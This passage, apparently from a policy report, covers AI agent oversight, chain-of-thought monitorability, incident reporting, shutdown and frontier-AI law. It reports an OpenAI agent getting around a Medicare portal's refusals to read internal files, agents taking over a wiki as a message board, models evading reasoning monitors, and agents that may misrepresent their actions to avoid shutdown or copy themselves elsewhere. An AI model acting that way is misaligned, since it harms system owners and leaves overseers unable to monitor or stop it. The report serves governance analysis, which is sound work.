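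Eight of the 45 items concern safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of those entries, or 56%. The share was 66% for agents sold to businesses to automate their work, the kind a housing office would probably buy. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card about the agent itself. A card about the underlying model is a poor substitute because it may not cover what the model does with a particular set of tools.

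The individual controls were also patchy:

- Twelve agents offered no monitoring of their use, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit.
- Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI system.
- Seven published stable technical details by which a website could recognise them, while six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary person's browser does.
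- One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a blank entry means that they found no published evidence of a control. The control may still exist, and business customers may learn more under contract. Some products will have changed since 2025. But *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. Responsibility is also divided, and better documentation would not fully fix that, because the vendor cannot foresee every office's use of its agent and the office cannot inspect the model.

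### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

A model such as GPT-6 Astra reasons in writing before it acts, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can warn of a harmful action before it happens, while a log entry about the action may come too late. The developer is usually best placed to run such a monitor, since only 10 of the 30 agents in the index showed users both their reasoning and a detailed record of their actions.

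The method depends on the text being a fair guide to what the model will do. In 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues signed a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra scored significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

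OpenAI measures the extent to which the model's written reasoning contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI sets up scenarios and asks what information a monitor would need to catch the model in each. In one set of tests it does not interfere with the model's signals, and in another it gives the model an incentive to evade the monitor. The post predicts that within a year, monitoring of this kind will very probably be unable to do the job that developers now give it.

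OpenAI is less pessimistic. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a long and complicated attack should still leave traces. That will be less reassuring if more capable models need less written reasoning for the same task. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that a score for how well a model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It links the less legible reasoning to a change in the model's architecture. If that is correct, better monitors alone may not restore the lost legibility.

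On 30 November OpenAI wrote that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable" and proposed monitorability as a condition for further progress, but it gave no new measurements. This trend gives the housing office a reason to monitor payments and file access itself, since these remain visible even if the model writes down very little. The office should also ask its vendor about monitorability at each update, because a new model may be better at the work but harder to supervise.

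### The Medicare portal and the late report

If the housing office finds that its agent has read the wrong files, it should tell the people affected, the vendor, the developer and the authorities, so that others can look for the same fault. A developer that discovers a problem should warn its customers and anyone whose systems the agent has entered. This works only if someone notices the incident and the warning reaches a person who can act. A case in Australia shows how both can go wrong, although it involved an internal OpenAI agent under evaluation, not a customer's.

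On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), the agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the refusal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

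Neither side noticed at the time. OpenAI found the break-in during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, begun after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the message the next afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

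Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened with an apology, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had considered it a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

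Most of the anger was about the 29 days, but the 54 days before them are more troubling, because a duty to report can't help with an incident that nobody has detected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Albanese accepted part of this criticism. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him promising that the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

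OpenAI says its new monitoring of training runs allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is a great improvement if the account is complete. The company told the hearing that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents and would support mandatory reporting. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia.

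The Medicare email was one of at least two late disclosures by OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company kept quiet for weeks about a swarm of its agents that had taken over a German wiki as a message board. According to Satter of Reuters, OpenAI responded that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour. That is fair for behaviour that stays inside a laboratory, but it is a weak excuse once an agent has entered someone else's computer, because nobody needs a new standard to know that the owner should be told.

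The Australian government also had reasons to keep the break-in quiet. In September a senior official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about it "without mutual agreement". Publicity would embarrass both the company and the agency, so a reporting system needs a recipient with less to lose from disclosure. It also needs a better channel for reports than a public inbox that staff check once a day.

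### Rollback and shutdown

Once the housing office knows about a fault, it can return to an earlier version of the agent. The vendor has to keep old versions available, and the office has to keep copies of its own instructions and settings, since a change in those may have caused the fault. Rolling back the software does not undo what the agent has already done. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that person back. Rolling back the assistant would not have restored the place either. The housing office therefore needs a record of every change the agent makes to a case file, so that staff can reverse the changes by hand.

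If no earlier version is safe, the office has to switch the agent off. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four had none, although they could work without supervision, and some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave errors, such as a payment that the case file lists as sent but the bank never received. The agencies therefore want developers to build agents that fail safely, keep some functions running if others break, and hand uncertain cases to a person.

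Dependence on the agent may be the greatest obstacle to shutdown. Suppose the office receives 1,000 applications a week and its remaining staff can process 400 by hand. A three-week shutdown would leave a backlog of 1,800 applications, which would take nine weeks to clear if the office can handle 1,200 a week once the agent returns. A manager who knows this will hesitate to switch the agent off over an ambiguous alert. Someone other than the manager may also make the decision, as customers of Claude Fable 5 found in June.

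A manual fallback can cover only the most urgent part of the service. If 300 of the weekly applications come from people close to eviction, staff who can process 400 a week can handle all 300 on time, provided they can identify these cases without the agent. They also need paper forms or simple software that works without the agent, and enough practice to remain competent. The office could run without the agent for a day every few months. This would slow the service somewhat, but it would show whether the fallback works before anyone needs it.

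Some agents create other agents to do parts of a task, and these might keep running after the main program is closed. The agencies warn that operators may not always see them. The office should cancel the access rights of every agent involved, which is much easier if it has kept an accurate register. It should then check from outside that the activity has stopped, because the agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. If an agent has copied itself to a computer elsewhere, the office can only cut off its own systems and ask that computer's owner for help.

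Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers controls that copy. If the housing office does this, it can switch the model off whenever it likes, and no foreign government or company can take it away. But if someone discovers a dangerous fault, the developer can only publish a warning and a corrected version. Every operator then has to hear about it and choose to act, and someone using the model to commit crimes has no reason to do so.

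## What do laws require, and who can stop a deployment?

A housing office can switch off its own agent, but it cannot make the developer withdraw a faulty model from other users. As of early December 2026, the European Union's AI Act is the only law in the table below that gives a public authority that power. US state laws require developers to publish information and report incidents, and the federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises.

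| Regime | In force | Whom it binds | Internal use | What developers publish or report | Outside checks | Power to block or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) and Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Companies offering such models in the EU; stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Largely outside the rules unless the model also reaches the EU market | Technical documents, safety reports, serious incidents | Usually, under the code; the Commission can also run tests | Yes, the European Commission |
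| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Yes, regular risk summaries to the state | Safety framework, report on each new model, critical incidents within 15 days | None required | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | AI auditors and verification organisations | No separate duty on developers | Auditors register with the state | Standards for those who do the checking | No |
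| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Broadly as in California | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | None required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed 2026, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Broadly as in California | Safety framework, incidents | Annual independent audits | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Nobody; six chief executives signed | No binding duty | No binding duty | Promised, not required | No |

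### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover every company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks found, guard the weights against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission.

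A Code of Practice that independent experts completed in July 2025 turns these duties into procedures. Under the code, a developer must always assess four dangers: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the code must give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

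For the first year nobody could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model directly or through experts, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request risks the same fine.

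The Act is weaker before release because it exempts research, testing and development on a model that has not yet reached the market. OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the exemption would probably have covered it.

### SB 53 and the incident it missed

California law does cover internal use. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.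 Penalties reach $1 million per violation, whereas the European maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion.

California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the attack fell below the reporting threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, but CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that this means 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. One provision that looks more promising covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it applies only outside tests designed to provoke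 such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A law meant to give early warning therefore had a trigger that is mostly met only after serious harm. The trigger is also slow to change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules about the law's definitions. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

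SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down and clearer liability for harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, predicted early in 2026 that audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026), but they returned sooner.

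*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi and a dozen co-writers led by Scott Singer, examines the first year of California's SB 53. They see the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. In the year since the law passed, they write, risks that had been hypothetical were documented, including models that found unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement.

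Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step", which seems a fair judgement of its design. Its results so far are less impressive because its provisions for verification are still weak. The law requires no outside audit, and it did not require anyone to report the best-known incident of its first year. The field is also small. Since finishing the paper, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives the incident reports.

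### Auditors, deadlines and a proposed shutdown power

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, while SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that assess models. Neither law requires every frontier model to pass an audit, a step Newsom's advisers recommended two months later.

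Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. These audits can catch a developer that breaks its own published rules, but a developer with weak rules could still pass. Tam also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government about the break-in at its Medicare portal, so it would have missed California's deadline by 14 days and New York's by 26. But the deadlines would have applied only if the break-in was serious enough to count as a safety incident, which is doubtful.

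Newsom changed his position after the summer's attacks. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some from the bill he had vetoed. Their report came out in November, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists its main proposals. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies instead of letting developers choose their own. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

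According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the report also proposes letting officials halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could go to court, but the model would stay off unless a judge intervened. Officials would have to use the mildest measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. All of this needs legislation, and lawmakers do not return to Sacramento until 7 December.

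In the same week as the report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks. If he wins, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent further attacks. But a lawsuit is reactive governance because it begins after the harm, in this case four months after.

### Washington's promises and one export order

The US has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. By June 2026, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that somewhat expanded the government's role but did not require testing. Developers can submit models for government cybersecurity evaluations under a voluntary framework, and Google voluntarily gave the government access to Gemini 4 Argon before releasing it.

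The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is similar. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves regulation possible. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Critics can quote the companies' public promise, but the accord sets no penalty for breaking it.

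The administration has also discouraged states from regulating AI, through an order Trump signed in December 2025. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill came from a Republican and resembled SB 53. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but then died in the Senate.

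In June, the US administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without any AI safety law. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), relaying an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the order required an export licence for any foreign person to access either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order after his department evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a technology ends up with the wrong users.

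Export control is a poor tool for preventing a loss of control. A developer with reliable checks on nationality could have kept serving Americans in June, and an agent that misbehaves is no safer when its operator is American. The episode shows that the US government can act within hours when it finds a legal basis. But officials had to rely on a law written for another purpose, so the order contained no safety test that Anthropic could try to meet.

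### The bills in Congress

Several federal bills would provide such a test. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could apply to a research prototype that nobody plans to sell.

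The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover that prototype. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, which began in a structured test of an unreleased model.

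Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers in September. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care adapts well to new dangers because it does not list specific ones, but nobody knows in advance what a court will find reasonable.

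Two further bills would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further by barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. GPT-6 Astra has already shown the second ability in tests, so the ban's scope depends heavily on how many of these criteria a system must meet.

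The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. A single national standard would spare companies from having to follow several sets of rules. But if it also barred stricter state laws, states could not close gaps like the one in SB 53.

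Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, which improves the prospects for legislation. They still need the president's signature or enough Republicans to override a veto. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final bill.

### Licensing on the model of aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the US should treat frontier models similarly to aircraft. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that the design is safe. Manufacturers and airlines then report faults, and the regulator can ground every aircraft of that type.

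Amodei would start with models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would test each one for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report incidents promptly. He wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, because a government could use its power to block releases to punish a company.

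Amodei earlier preferred disclosure and had mixed feelings about SB 1047. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about what form the risks would take to write good rules. He also says Anthropic learned from its own safety framework that, under a rigid list of requirements, those that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. He now thinks Claude Mythos Preview has settled the question of whether the dangers are real. But the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still regards mandated transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

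The comparison with aircraft is useful mainly because someone other than the manufacturer examines the evidence before the public bears the risk, and a certificate can be withdrawn later. Frontier models lack much of what makes this work in aviation. Engineers know much more about why aircraft fail than about why models do, and a model, unlike an aircraft, might behave better when it is being inspected. A model can also endanger people during training or testing, whereas an aircraft in its hangar does not.

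Amodei's proposal partly accounts for danger before release, since it includes automated research among the risks to test for, but the power it gives the government applies to deployment. He adds that the most powerful systems may one day resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that the law would then have to be stricter.

### How high a bar does Anthropic's draft bill set?

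In October Anthropic turned the proposal into a draft federal bill and circulated it among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could stop a model only if it threatened, foreseeably and soon, to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or gravely injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay.

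Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order one. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law.

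The bill's $1 billion damage threshold matters less than it seems, because the bill concerns future harm. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less damage than that, but the department could argue that the next attack might reach it. Proving that such damage was imminent would be harder. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to bear the burden of proof and make a safety case before release. Under this draft, a model may stay in use until the government persuades a judge that it should not.

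The timing is also a problem. An outside evaluator who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare its case. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, so the whole break-in could have fitted within those 72 hours.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to want a judge involved. The government would have struggled to meet this standard in June, when it acted on a jailbreak whose results Anthropic could reproduce with much weaker models. But the company also has grounds to worry about arbitrary power. In March, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for firms with links to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later paused the designation.

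In AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. For an agent that is already loose, California's proposal to stop the model first and have a court review the order quickly seems better than Anthropic's sequence. A mistaken order would cost the developer some days of sales. In a dispute about an ordinary product feature, there is time to go to a judge before stopping the model.

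### Objections to binding rules

Strict rules may protect the companies that are already ahead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking such protection. Large firms bear the costs of compliance more easily. If testing and reporting cost $10 million a year, they would take 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion.

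Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies. Under SB 53's thresholds, a start-up or a university laboratory has few or no obligations. Anthropic's framework would also cover developers that train very large models and spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if they sell little. This would be a sensible addition, because a model can be dangerous before its developer earns anything from it.

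However, exemptions leave a gap that grows as training becomes more efficient. If training became three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is far below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. Legislators can lower the threshold, but rules written for the largest companies would then cover more and more small developers. Testing what a model can do would track the danger better than counting operations, provided somebody runs the tests.

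A second worry is that regulators will not be able to do their job. Governments employ few people who understand frontier models, and AI companies can pay such people more. Amodei acknowledges that regulators in general often lack the information to make good decisions. The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

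Private auditors could ease the shortage of expertise, but they depend on the laboratories they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. Under California's idea, the state would assign auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, which addresses that pressure more directly. An understaffed agency could also manage this task, since choosing a competent auditor is easier than examining a model.

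Opponents also say that regulation will drive development abroad or let China take the lead. Trump has cited competition with China as a reason to speed up development. The objection is weak against rules on products, because a company that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still have to meet the EU's rules to sell in Europe, and few developers would want to give up so large a market. It is stronger against rules on training and internal use, because a developer could do both in a country without such rules, as long as it could get enough chips and electricity there.

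Amodei responds by proposing a coalition of democracies that would adopt compatible safety rules, share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. A developer that moved outside the coalition to avoid the rules would then also lose its supply of chips. This could work for countries in the coalition, but it could make cooperation on safety with other countries harder, since a government that cannot buy the chips has less reason to accept the rules that go with them.

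### What governments have agreed with one another

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. The channel commits the two governments to talk, but it doesn't limit either country's models or give either side a right to inspect the other's laboratories. It could still be valuable if an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into computers in the other, because officials could explain the intrusion to a known contact before anyone mistook it for an attack.

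Britain has proposed a compact on AI for the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the US and China. The proposal does not yet commit any country to anything. Even if the members adopted it, the compact alone would not let one country stop a model in another's territory. Each country would need its own law to stop a model, and the US still usually relies on the developer's consent instead.

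## Do developers keep the commitments they make?

When a government relies on a developer's consent, the public depends on the developer's promises. A promise doesn't protect the public if it requires very little, if the company breaks it, or if the company withdraws it when keeping it becomes expensive. Outside researchers have looked for all three problems, mostly in documents the companies chose to publish.

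### How much the companies promise

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, rated the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. They based their 65 criteria on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it ignores and 100% on one it meets perfectly, and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

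Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, came last with 8%. Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry has to meet the standards of much older ones. A fairer standard is what the companies already promise between them. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would reach 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting commitments its peers have already made.

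Even the leaders were weak on measures against loss of control, for which the median score was 6%. Anthropic promised to develop a case that its models were safe but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind described research in progress. No company scored above 10% for promising to search for kinds of danger not already on its list. This gap is serious because few people would have listed agents that organise a break-in through an improvised message board. No framework promised that outside evaluators could publish without interference, although Anthropic has since given METR much of that freedom.

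These ratings cover only what companies wrote, so a careless developer with a well-written policy will score higher than a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues rated.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July edition, the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies. It used 37 indicators in six areas, including safety tests, harm to users and the treatment of whistleblowers. It also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

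Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Some of the graders have strong views on policy. Stuart Russell, for example, co-wrote the argument for prohibiting certain long-term planning agents, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Companies could also earn credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now or for answering the institute's survey, neither of which makes a model safer. The institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful. Still, two quite different methods ranked the same two companies highest and rated even those well short of adequate.

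### Checking promises against conduct

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the criteria and Apple met 4. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven had published no qualifying evidence in this area.

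A zero here means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. Some high marks are also uninformative, since several companies passed the questions on labelling AI-made images and sound because they had no models that produce either. Two researchers who scored every answer separately agreed on only 76% of them at first, because the wording of the commitments made it hard to judge, for example, when a company had done enough to "protect children". Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether a company had acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

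| Company | Framework, Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 67% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | F | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded | 50% |
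| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | 43% |

Microsoft, where Horvitz works, met 73% of the White House conditions, but its own framework scored 18%. The two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. But every company in the table with both scores looks good when it only has to show that it did something about a loosely worded pledge, and much worse when judged on whether it promised anything precise.

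Some broken promises are easy to spot because a document is missing. Stelling and colleagues list six developers, including Mistral, that promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not. They also report that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was harder to settle. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards and so breaking SB 53, which requires large developers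 to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and experts' judgment, it had concluded that this model did not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, saw no ambiguity in the text. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

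Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it explained the rule only when a stricter reading would have delayed a product, so outsiders could not have known beforehand what it had promised. SB 53 may make this worse, because a developer risks a fine for breaking a precise promise but much less for making a vague one. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company of OpenAI's size. In a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, Scott Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. That choice may matter more than the size of the fine.

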